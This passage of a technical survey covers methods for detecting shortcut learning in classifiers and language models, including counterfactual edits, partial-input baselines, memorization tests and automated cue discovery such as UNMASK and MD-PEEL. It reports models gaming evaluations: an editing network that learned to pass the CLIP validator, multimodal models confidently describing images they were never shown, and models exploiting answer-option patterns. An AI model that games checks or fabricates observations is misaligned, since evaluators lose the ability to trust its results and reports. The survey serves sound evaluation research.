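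In a separate test, Alavi trained a network to make edits that changed a classifier's output as much as possible while still passing a validator, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Of the edits that altered the object, CLIP accepted 79 percent on pictures of cats and dogs and 92 percent on birds. In one run on cats and dogs, the accepted edits covered 70 to 99 percent of the picture with a nearly identical pattern. CLIP still gave many of them a probability of 0.53 to 0.60 for the correct animal. There were only two classes, and 0.5 was enough to pass.

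The network had learned to get past this validator, so CLIP would probably accept damaging edits from an ordinary editor less often. These figures are the share of damaging edits that CLIP accepted. The share of accepted edits that were damaging was lower, at 57 and 47 percent among the editors the procedure kept. Requiring a probability of 0.8 and adding options such as "random noise" reduced the number of damaging edits, but CLIP still accepted 56 and 87 percent of those that remained.

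A validator can also rely on the shortcut itself. CLIP's own worst-group accuracy was 71.0 percent on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with land and water backgrounds. CLIP might therefore accept a damaged waterbird because there is still water behind it, or reject an intact one because the background is now a forest.

One remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted edits. If an auditor checks 50 and finds no bad ones, the true rate of bad edits is below 5.8 percent with 95 percent confidence, because at that rate the chance of drawing 50 good edits is 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. This assumes the auditor makes no mistakes.

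Alavi used two models to audit generated edits. In the pilot, they flagged only 43 to 56 percent of the edits in which InstructPix2Pix had redrawn the object. Redrawing an object does not always change what it is, so the number of real misses is unknown. But if an auditor caught only half of the bad edits, the true rate of bad edits could still be nearly 12 percent even if all 50 edits in a sample passed.

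A strict audit can also reject a real shortcut cue. In a test on hair colour in photographs of faces, gender was the shortcut cue. The auditors judged that 11 of 33 gender edits had also changed the hair colour or the person. They may have judged the edits fairly, but the procedure then dropped "man" as a candidate cue and missed the shortcut.

### Traces of the generator

Even an accurate edit can leave slightly unusual textures or sharpness, which may affect a model's output. One remedy is to run the same generator on the same region without asking for a change, then subtract the effect of that repainting from the effect of the real edit. Alavi did this by having the generator repaint each region from a description of what was already there.

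This placebo edit was not always harmless, because repainting flipped the background in up to 23 percent of cases. When the instruction was to add something to the watermarked bird pictures, the real edits flipped the background 13.9 percent of the time and the placebo edits 16.7 percent. The car pictures contained a second shortcut cue, an object beside the car, which the real edits changed in about 70 percent of cases and the placebo edits in about 68 percent. Subtracting the placebo effect from the real effect would therefore hide almost any reliance on that object.

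Another remedy is to repeat the test with a second generator. Wen and colleagues redid all 1,306 edits with an older inpainting model, which works on a different principle and sometimes leaves visible flaws. The differences between people and models persisted, including the models' greater dependence on object size, so they are unlikely to come from the quirks of one generator. However, two generators can still share a bias. Both might fill a gap beside a lake with more water, because photographs usually show water there.

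Generators also change things outside the outline. When Nano Banana 2 removed a television with a pink light, the glow on the wall disappeared too. Wen and colleagues measured how much each picture changed outside the removed object. The amount of change was only weakly correlated with the object's size (−0.17), and the changes affected people and nearly all the models about equally. The human annotators would not have caught these changes because they checked only whether the object was gone.

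### Rewriting text twice

A language model that rewrites a text to change one feature will often also correct spelling, shorten sentences or alter the tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) cancels many of these side effects by comparing two rewritten texts with each other, instead of comparing a rewritten text with the original. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's responses and stand in for human preferences during training.

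Take a text that has the feature. The first rewrite removes the feature and the second puts it back. If R is the reward model's score, the two ways of estimating the feature's effect are

single rewrite: R(original) − R(rewritten once)

double rewrite: R(rewritten twice) − R(rewritten once).

If a text lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Both subtractions are then reversed, so that the effect is always the score with the feature minus the score without it.

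In one experiment, the feature was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that did start with one. The rewriting model corrected the typos although nobody had asked it to. Two of their reviews show the result:

| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
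|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

For the first review, the single rewrite estimates the effect of starting with a vowel as −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. This difference comes entirely from the typos, which lowered the original's score by two points and which the first rewrite removed. Both rewritten versions are free of typos, so the double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the whole experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero.

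Reward models in actual use tend to give longer responses higher scores, and a simple comparison of long and short responses suggests that length itself has a large effect. The double rewrite gave much smaller effects for these models, so much of their apparent preference for length may come from other features of long responses.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if two conditions hold. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. The first condition fails if, for example, the rewriter adds detail when it makes a review positive but not when it makes one negative. The second can fail when the classifier is almost certain of its answer, because a side effect has little room to change the probability.

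Rewriting twice does not help when the first rewrite leaves the feature in place. Both versions then contain it, so the difference is close to zero and the evaluator misses a real shortcut. Reber and colleagues read their rewrites to judge whether they had worked, but this check is possible only for a feature that someone has already named.

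## Withholding the part of the input that the task needs

Masks, swaps and counterfactual edits aim to remove a cue and keep the core feature. In a partial-input test, the evaluator instead removes the core feature and checks whether a model can still predict the label. If it can, something in the rest of the input is enough to predict the label, and the evaluator can detect this without naming the cue.

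Suppose an evaluator cuts a rectangle containing the bird out of 1,000 test photographs, 700 of which show landbirds. A model that guesses at random between the two classes scores 50 percent, but one that always answers "landbird" scores 70. The accuracy a on the partial input therefore needs two comparisons:

excess over chance = a − 1/k, where k is the number of classes

excess over the majority class = a − m, where m is the share of the most common class

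If a model scores 85 percent without the birds, it is 35 points above chance and 15 points above the score from always answering "landbird", the majority class. The 15-point margin is the evidence of a cue, and with a standard error of about 1.1 points, it is far too large to be luck. A score of 72 percent would also be well above chance, but it would be weak evidence because always answering "landbird" does almost as well.

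The evaluator can train a new model on the cut photographs or test the existing model on them. Training a new model shows whether the dataset contains a cue that is sufficient for the task. Testing the existing model shows whether it can do the task using only such a cue, but the cut photographs differ from those it was trained on, so missingness bias may lower its score.

### Inference without the premise

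The test became well known through natural language inference, where the label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise. Without the premise, a model should do little better than always guessing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using MNLI and SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are image captions.

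| Test set | Hypothesis only | Majority class | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% | 32.7 points |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% | 18.5 points |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 52.3% | 35.2% | 17.1 points |

Poliak and colleagues found a similar result that same year. Their hypothesis-only model beat the majority-class baseline on SNLI by 35 points, according to Srikanth and Rudinger's *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022).

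Gururangan and colleagues trace the cues to the way people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. They often added a negation to make a contradiction, or a purpose such as "to catch a stick" to make a neutral sentence. That phrase comes from the example in the workers' instructions, which may have encouraged the habit. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers still succeed when language models replace the crowd workers.

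### Multiple choice without the question

Current language models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). All twelve scored well above chance when given only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, where chance is 25 percent.

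Training on the options raises the score further. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small language model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On held-out questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it scored 41 percent, up from 23 percent before fine-tuning. Chance is 10 percent. On the original MMLU, which has four options, the fine-tuned model scored 39 percent. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to tell from correct answers.

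A model that tends to pick the same letter can seem to be using a cue in the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges, in which option A is correct about 29 percent of the time. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92 percent of the time and scored 29.2 percent.

To correct for this, Ovcharov moves the correct option into each of the four positions in turn and averages the scores. A model that picks A 92 percent of the time, regardless of the options' content, scores 92 percent when the correct option is at A. Its scores for the other three positions add up to 8 percent, so its average across all four is 25 percent, which is chance. After this correction, GPT-5.6 still had an excess of 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, while 14 of the 18 models tested had no more than 3.1.

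### Visual questions without the image

When a question is about a picture, the evaluator can leave the picture out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with several leading models of late 2025. MMMU-Pro contains academic questions with four options, so chance is 25 percent. MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) have five options, so chance is 20 percent. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

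| Benchmark | Model | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |

Asadi and colleagues state that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the image was higher than the accuracy the image added. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. On MicroVQA, the model scored 32.1 without the image, and the image added 36.7 points.

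The models often described the missing picture as though they had seen it. On questions written to test for this, they confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. A model's explanation is therefore a poor way to tell whether it used the image.

Newer models also keep much of their accuracy without the needed input on some benchmarks but not on others. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4 percent with the images and 54.3 percent without them. Eight of the other models in that study cannot run without an image, so they received a plain grey one, which could bring back missingness bias.

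In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6-Astra's score fell from 53.6 to 6.6 percent when it no longer received the visual material. The model attempted each of the 522 tasks three times, which helps to separate cues from luck because a cue in the text should lead to the same correct answer every time. Without the visual material, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. Random guessing on 77 yes-or-no questions would give about 67 passed at least once and about 10 passed all three times. These results therefore give no sign of a cue that the model could use consistently.

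### Medical images and implausible labels

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, the model outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared it with on held-out test questions, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 percent. The radiologists had not trained on hundreds of thousands of similar questions, so they had no chance to learn the benchmark's patterns. The result shows that a model can score high using only patterns in the wording and answers, but it does not measure how much the multimodal models use the X-rays.

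Removing the relevant anatomy from an image tests whether a network relies on cues elsewhere in it. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers masked different regions of chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye, then compared how well convolutional networks performed. They found strong evidence of shortcut learning in the chest X-rays. They found none for glaucoma, an eye disease, but warn that a network can look at the correct region and still use the wrong feature. Masking the whole region would remove that feature too, so the test would miss this kind of shortcut.

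If an evaluator blacks out exactly the lungs, the mask still shows their outline, which some diseases change. A classifier could then score above the baseline by using a genuine sign of disease. A rectangle over the whole chest would hide the outline but would also hide more of the possible shortcut cues.

Another version of the test keeps the whole image but replaces the label with something the image shouldn't reveal. Hill and colleagues (2024) trained models that predicted patients' diets from knee X-rays. A knee doesn't directly show what someone eats, so the models must have used something associated with diet. For example, they might have detected which X-ray machine was used, if hospitals in regions with different eating habits used different machines. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that models' internal representations of medical images can also reveal patients' demographic attributes, which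 a model could use to predict diet indirectly.

Such a result shows that the images contain more information than the diagnosis requires, and that a network can find it. It does not show that an arthritis model trained on the same X-rays uses that information. The information may not predict arthritis in the training data, and even if it does, the model may not rely on it.

An implausible label can also have a legitimate connection to the image. Diet affects body weight, and weight can change the soft tissue around a knee. One control is to predict diet from age, sex, weight and hospital without the X-ray. If these predictions are as accurate as the X-ray model's, those variables could explain its result, but the evaluator would still need an intervention to find out which of them the X-ray model used.

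### What a low score can miss

A cue may work only when a model sees the whole input. To show this, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together determined the label. If the premise contained A, for example, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. If the premise contained C or E, the same three words meant different labels.

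Each code word on its own fitted all three labels equally well, so a model that saw only the premise or only the hypothesis could not use the code. A model that saw both could score 100 percent without understanding either sentence. Partial-input tests on both halves would therefore have missed the code.

They also found a possible example in the real dataset. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1 percent, and adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 percent. The 4.5-point gain is 15 percent of the 29.9 points the first model missed.

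Feng and colleagues consider this word useless to a person and therefore part of a shortcut. That is debatable for one of their examples, in which the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". People usually smile for cameras, so the word is weak but real evidence for a contradiction. The code-word experiment proves the point without this example.

A low score may also mean only that the test used a weak model. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) reports giving Qwen3-8B only the questions and options from a video benchmark. The model scored 23.8 percent, slightly below chance, and the paper concludes that language patterns alone cannot solve the questions. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one small model.

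In Ovcharov's examination, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, saw the options of each question in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed any question that it answered correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20.4 percent from the options alone, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent. Haiku scored below chance because the filter had removed the questions it got right, so its score gave little indication of what another model could do.

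Training a model on part of a benchmark can also reveal cues that the model did not already know. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part, so that every question is answered by a model that has not trained on it. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 percent on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a video benchmark about objects and spaces, and 24.2 percent on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images. After training, it scored 39.1 and 29.5 percent. The two benchmarks looked equally sound in the ordinary blind test, which involves no training, but VSI-Bench contained much stronger patterns. For example, more than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2".

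The wording of the prompt can also lower the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. They suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark only when the missing image goes unmentioned. The model may also answer more cautiously when told. When Balepur and colleagues replaced their prompt, which encouraged "any strategy necessary", with a standard one, some models scored lower, mainly because they declined to answer more often. Evaluators should therefore report refusals separately from wrong answers.

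### A cue that suffices may not be the cue a model uses

A high partial-input score shows that a cue exists and that some model can use it. A model that sees the full input has other evidence and may not need the cue.

Gururangan and colleagues classed the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right as easy and the others as hard. The best of three standard models, all of which saw both sentences, scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. That may be true, but the hard examples could also be more difficult in other ways, and 72.7 percent is still far above chance.

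Srikanth and Rudinger tested reliance more directly by changing the premise and leaving the hypothesis alone. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put the girl in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara, which entails it. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

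The table shows how often a RoBERTa model that saw both sentences gave the new correct label. There were 50 examples for each change.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The model's average accuracy on examples with rewritten premises is 73 percent, so it clearly uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70 percent, but it was 42 percent for examples that changed from neutral to entailment. The same model scored 91 percent on ordinary SNLI examples. Some of the drop may be due to cues in the hypothesis, and some to the rewritten premises being harder. The experiment shows that the model can override the cues, but it doesn't rule out that the model still uses them. *Measuring and Improving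 Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) studies more tasks and finds that reliance on partial-input cues varies with the task and the data.

Comparing a model's answers with and without an image raises the same difficulty. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a single answer given with the image does not show whether the model ignored the image, and uses a comparison of the two answers as a proxy. But two identical answers can have different causes. Without the X-ray, a model might guess "pneumonia" from the wording of the question, and with the X-ray, it might give the same answer because it sees pneumonia there. Questions whose wording suggests the wrong answer are more informative, because a model that uses the image should change its answer when the image is provided.

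Asadi and colleagues provide a hint of this kind. They removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on these, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. It may have repeated some of the wrong guesses it had made from the text alone. However, the difference is less than two standard errors, and misleading answer options could also have caused it.

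Their filter also removes many questions that contain no cue. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent of the questions, so the filter would discard about half of a sound benchmark. The 77 percent it removed from MicroVQA is therefore not an estimate of how many questions a model can answer without an image.

For multiple choice, an evaluator can measure what a model gains from the options when it also has the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compare accuracy with options, A_MC, to accuracy when the model has to write its own answer, A_FT:

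E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

The formula allows for lucky guesses among k options. If a model scores 90 percent with four options and 70 percent without them, E = 0.65 − 0.525 = 0.125, so 12.5 points of its score depend on having the options. Some of those points may come from sound reasoning, such as trying each option in an equation. Another test lets the model reason about the question before it sees the options, then requires an immediate one-letter answer. The model then has little opportunity to use cues in the options, but the test doesn't work for models that always reason before they answer.

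Editing the suspected cue remains the most direct test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies it to language models asked to find the error in a record of another AI agent's work. The test moves one cue in the record and leaves the error where it was, so a change in the answer must come from the cue. This requires naming the cue first, which the partial-input test does not.

### Inferring the missing question or remembering it

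A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have inferred the question. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning that three models wrote when given only the answer options. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but the models also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the meaning of the original in 83 percent of cases where the model then chose the right option, compared with 9 percent where it chose the wrong one.

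This supports the idea that inferring the question helps, though a model might also remember the question from its training data. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out memorization. A model's written reasoning may also omit what determined its answer. To check for this, the researchers altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one. The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration, which is reassuring for obvious cues but less so for subtle ones.

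Changing the options can expose a shallow strategy. Balepur and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the answer options to a question about what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, but withheld the question itself. The model correctly chose "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

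In other cases, picking the right option without the question still requires some of the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test. One question in Ovcharov's examination asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option uses the civil code's wording, "minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one has "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the code can recognize its wording without seeing the question, which shows legal knowledge but not the ability to apply it to a case.

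Brown and colleagues' method helps separate such knowledge from patterns in a benchmark. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training on the text left Qwen2-7B's score almost unchanged (34.2 percent before and 33.6 after). Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the questions correctly without the image, so it probably relied on what it had learned in its original training. *MMGist* (2026) reports a similar text-only accuracy on MMMU, 51.2 percent. Neither result shows whether the models knew the subject or had seen the questions before.

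Evaluators often test whether a model has memorized a question by giving it the beginning and checking whether it completes the rest. Anand (2026) found in *How Much Is Left Matters* that this test raises many false alarms. Given the first 60 percent of a problem from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closely reproduced the rest 22.6 percent of the time. The rate was 31.5 percent when at most eight words were missing and 5.5 percent when at least 25 were, because short endings are easier to predict. When Anand counted only the problems that models from other families could not complete in the same way, the rate fell to 11.4 percent.

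The test can also miss memorized questions. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 endings exactly. A model fine-tuned from it showed almost no such recall in Anand's tests, though it may still have benefited from having seen the problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses a related test in which the model must restore a hidden answer option. DeepSeek-R1 recovered at least half of the option in 76.6 percent of cases, but when the hidden text was a word of the question, it never recovered the exact word. The paper interprets this as diffuse memory, but Anand's results suggest that some of the overlap could come from predictable wording.

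Items written after a model's training ended offer a cleaner comparison because the model cannot have memorized them. If it does as well on these as on older items of the same kind when the question is withheld, it must be using a cue in the options or an inference from them.

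## Proposing candidate cues automatically and testing each one

A partial-input test can show that a dataset contains a cue without identifying it. To remove the cue from the full input and measure how much a model relies on it, an evaluator needs a description of the cue. Several methods now produce candidate descriptions automatically and test each one. The candidates come from the model's errors, clusters of failures or a language model, and each source works only under certain assumptions.

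### Candidates from the model's errors

If a bird classifier relies on the background, many of its mistakes should be landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to train more robust models. They trained one model briefly, collected the training examples it misclassified, and trained a second model with those examples repeated many times. The method assumes that a model stopped early has learned the easy shortcut and little else, so its errors are the examples where the shortcut fails.

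On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land, the group that ordinary training handles worst, but this group made up only 19.1 percent of the errors. Waterbirds on water, whose background agrees with the label, are about 22 percent of the training data and were 2.4 times as common among the errors, so they must have been about half of the errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model got them wrong because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. An evaluator searching these errors for a cue would therefore see many pictures in which the cue and the label agree.

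Just Train Twice needs no group labels on the training data but still uses them on the validation data. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images labelled by bird and background. The final model's worst-group accuracy was 86.7 percent with these settings and 62.5 percent with settings chosen by average accuracy. As few as 119 labelled validation images were enough, but labelling them by group requires knowing that the background is the cue.

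*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) uses a trained reference model to split the data into environments. According to *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), the method chooses the split so that inputs the reference model represents with the same features have different labels in different environments. If the reference model classifies the red and green digits by colour alone, one environment gets the digits whose colour matches the label and the other gets the rest. A second training stage then drops colour because its relation to the label reverses between the two environments.

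If the reference model relied on shape, the same procedure would drop shape. The method therefore assumes that the reference model relies on the cue that should be dropped, and the 2020 paper leaves open how to choose such a model. This explains why the method, which Lin and colleagues tested under the name EIIL, failed on MCOLOR, where colour is the core feature.

### Clusters of failures and language models

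Both of these methods return sets of examples without naming the cue. Clustering can divide the examples into smaller groups that may have a common cause. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a method by Sohoni and colleagues that clusters a trained model's internal features, on the assumption that examples with the same cue lie close together. The clusters are only numbered, so a person has to work out what the examples in each one share.

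Wiles and colleagues name candidate cues by clustering a model's failures and captioning them, then generate new images to refine the result. But the images in a cluster of misclassified landbirds might all contain water, gulls and a grey sky, and a caption cannot show which of these misled the model.

A language model can also propose cues without examining any errors. This assumes that the model would come up with the cue and can describe it in words. Proposals are easy to generate, so most of the work is in testing them.

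### How UNMASK tests a text pattern

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method from August 2026, starts with 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, balanced across the three labels. GPT-4o receives the pairs in batches of 40, without the labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations, and another checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. The same line can find the cue in the data and later check whether an edit has removed it.

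The 125 batches produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. UNMASK then tests each remaining candidate for an association with each of the three labels, using Fisher's exact test on 70 percent of the data. That makes 172 × 3 = 516 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 26 would pass by chance even if no candidate were associated with any label.

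To limit such chance findings, Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m.

This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted patterns at or below 5 percent. The accepted patterns must then pass again on the other 30 percent of the data. UNMASK ranks the remaining patterns by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps ten.

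UNMASK next screens the patterns on counterexamples, which are pairs that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests. For example, "The shop is not open" follows from "The shop is shut", so a model that answers "contradiction" may be reacting to the "not". UNMASK compares how often the model gives the suggested label on counterexamples and on pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed on both BERT and RoBERTa. Passing is weak evidence that a model relies on a pattern, since the counterexamples might just be harder.

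UNMASK then edits the sentences. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and the code checks that the pattern is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit j,

Δpⱼ = p(suggested label | edited pair j) − p(suggested label | original pair j).

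The model counts as relying on the pattern if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. Comparing each pair with its own edited version keeps differences between sentences from adding noise.

In all three training runs, this test confirmed the same nine of the ten patterns on BERT and the same six on RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten, with p-values from one run of each model.

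| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp, BERT | p-value, BERT | p-value, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | <0.001 | 0.003 |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
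| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | 0.003 | 0.911 |
| Opposite absolutes | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | 0.007 | 0.173 |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | 0.113 | 0.140 |

### Why a strong correlation did not imply reliance

What a model learns about a pattern depends on the pattern's odds ratio, how common it is, and what else in the same sentences predicts the label. The pattern in the fourth row occurs in only 4.2 percent of contradictions, and a model that can recognize those contradictions from other words gains little by learning it. Removing the pattern barely changed RoBERTa's probabilities, but the same edits lowered BERT's by 6.8 points.

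The last row is much weaker evidence because the pattern is rare. The published figures are consistent with only six sentence pairs containing the pattern in the 30 percent of the data used for replication, five of them contradictions. With three balanced labels, the probability of getting at least five contradictions in six pairs by chance is 0.018, which matches the paper's p-value. So few examples are compatible with a true odds ratio anywhere from just above 1 to more than 80.

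The editing test for this pattern had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that its power was 0.34, so it would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times in three. The average change in BERT was 0.32 standard deviations for this pattern and 0.28 for negation, which passed easily with 421 pairs.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on sentiment classification, where the patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". The average odds ratio was about 5 on both datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. But none of the patterns they could test, five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, met the criteria for reliance. The average change in probability was below one percentage point.

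They expected this because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. They also write that the model has learned to ignore these patterns, but an unchanged prediction doesn't show that. The edit has to preserve the sentiment, so a review that loses "terrible" must still be negative in some other way. If the prediction stays the same, the model recognizes the other wording too, and "terrible" may still have affected the original prediction.

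### How reliable the edits are

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. The edits preserved the label in 49 of 50 online comments from a toxicity dataset and 45 of 50 MNLI pairs. The five MNLI failures were borderline edits, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

Even a few such failures matter when the measured effects are small. Suppose 10 percent of the edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model correctly lowers the probability of "contradiction" by 60 points on each. Those edits alone would lower the average by 6 points, which is most of the 7.9 points measured for negation.

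The choice of sentences could also exaggerate the effects. The edited pairs came from the models' own training data and already had the label that the pattern suggests. Models often assign a probability near 1 to the labels of pairs they were trained on, so almost any rewrite would lower it. A placebo edit, which rewrites the sentence but keeps the pattern, would measure this effect, but UNMASK's criteria don't include one. However, the small changes in RoBERTa and in the sentiment models show that rewriting a sentence doesn't always cause a large drop.

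The toxicity dataset, CivilComments, has human labels for eight identity groups, which can be used to check the proposals themselves. UNMASK had no access to those labels, yet six of its ten patterns contained identity words, and together they covered every group except "male" and "female". Picking the ten words most associated with the toxic label recovered none of the groups, because all ten were insults.

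The CivilComments pattern with the largest effect, a drop of 66.8 points on BERT, was the presence of words such as "idiot" and "stupid". These words are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so this pattern may not be a shortcut cue.

### Comparing failures with confident successes

Alavi (November 2026) combines errors, captions and edits in a procedure called MD-PEEL, short for mistake-driven PEEL. It works as follows:

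1. For each class, it collects a "trouble set" of up to 200 held-out images that the model misclassified or barely got right. It also collects a "history" of the 500 training images that the model classified correctly with the most confidence.
2. A vision-language model captions both sets. CLIP scores how well each of a few hundred words fits each image, and statistical tests find the words that fit one set better than the other.
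3. A language model combines these differences into hypotheses, such as "waterfront scenes are more common in the trouble set", and discards those about the object itself. Up to eight per class go on to testing.
4. The language model turns each hypothesis into a pair of edits, "remove" and "add". An editor applies the "remove" edit to 100 history images of the class and the "add" edit to 100 trouble images.
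5. The procedure measures how much each edit changes the margin, meaning the model's raw score for the class minus its score for the alternative.
6. If the "remove" edit lowers the margin, or the "add" edit raises it, significantly more than irrelevant edits do, it confirms the hypothesis. It then retrains the model on edited images and starts again.

The procedure assumes that the shortcut fails on some of the held-out images. On Waterbirds, 93 percent of the landbirds in the trouble set were on water, compared with none in the history, so the background stood out. On the harder version of Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds in different locations, the held-out images had the same mix of locations as the training images. The model made at most five errors per class, and the trouble set and the history barely differed in location. None of the hypotheses confirmed there matched the location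 keywords Alavi had fixed in advance.

Discovery does not depend on class labels. In one variant, the trouble set consisted of images on which the model had low confidence or disagreed with a second model trained from a different random seed. This variant confirmed the same edits as the labelled version in all nine runs on the three datasets with exact edits.

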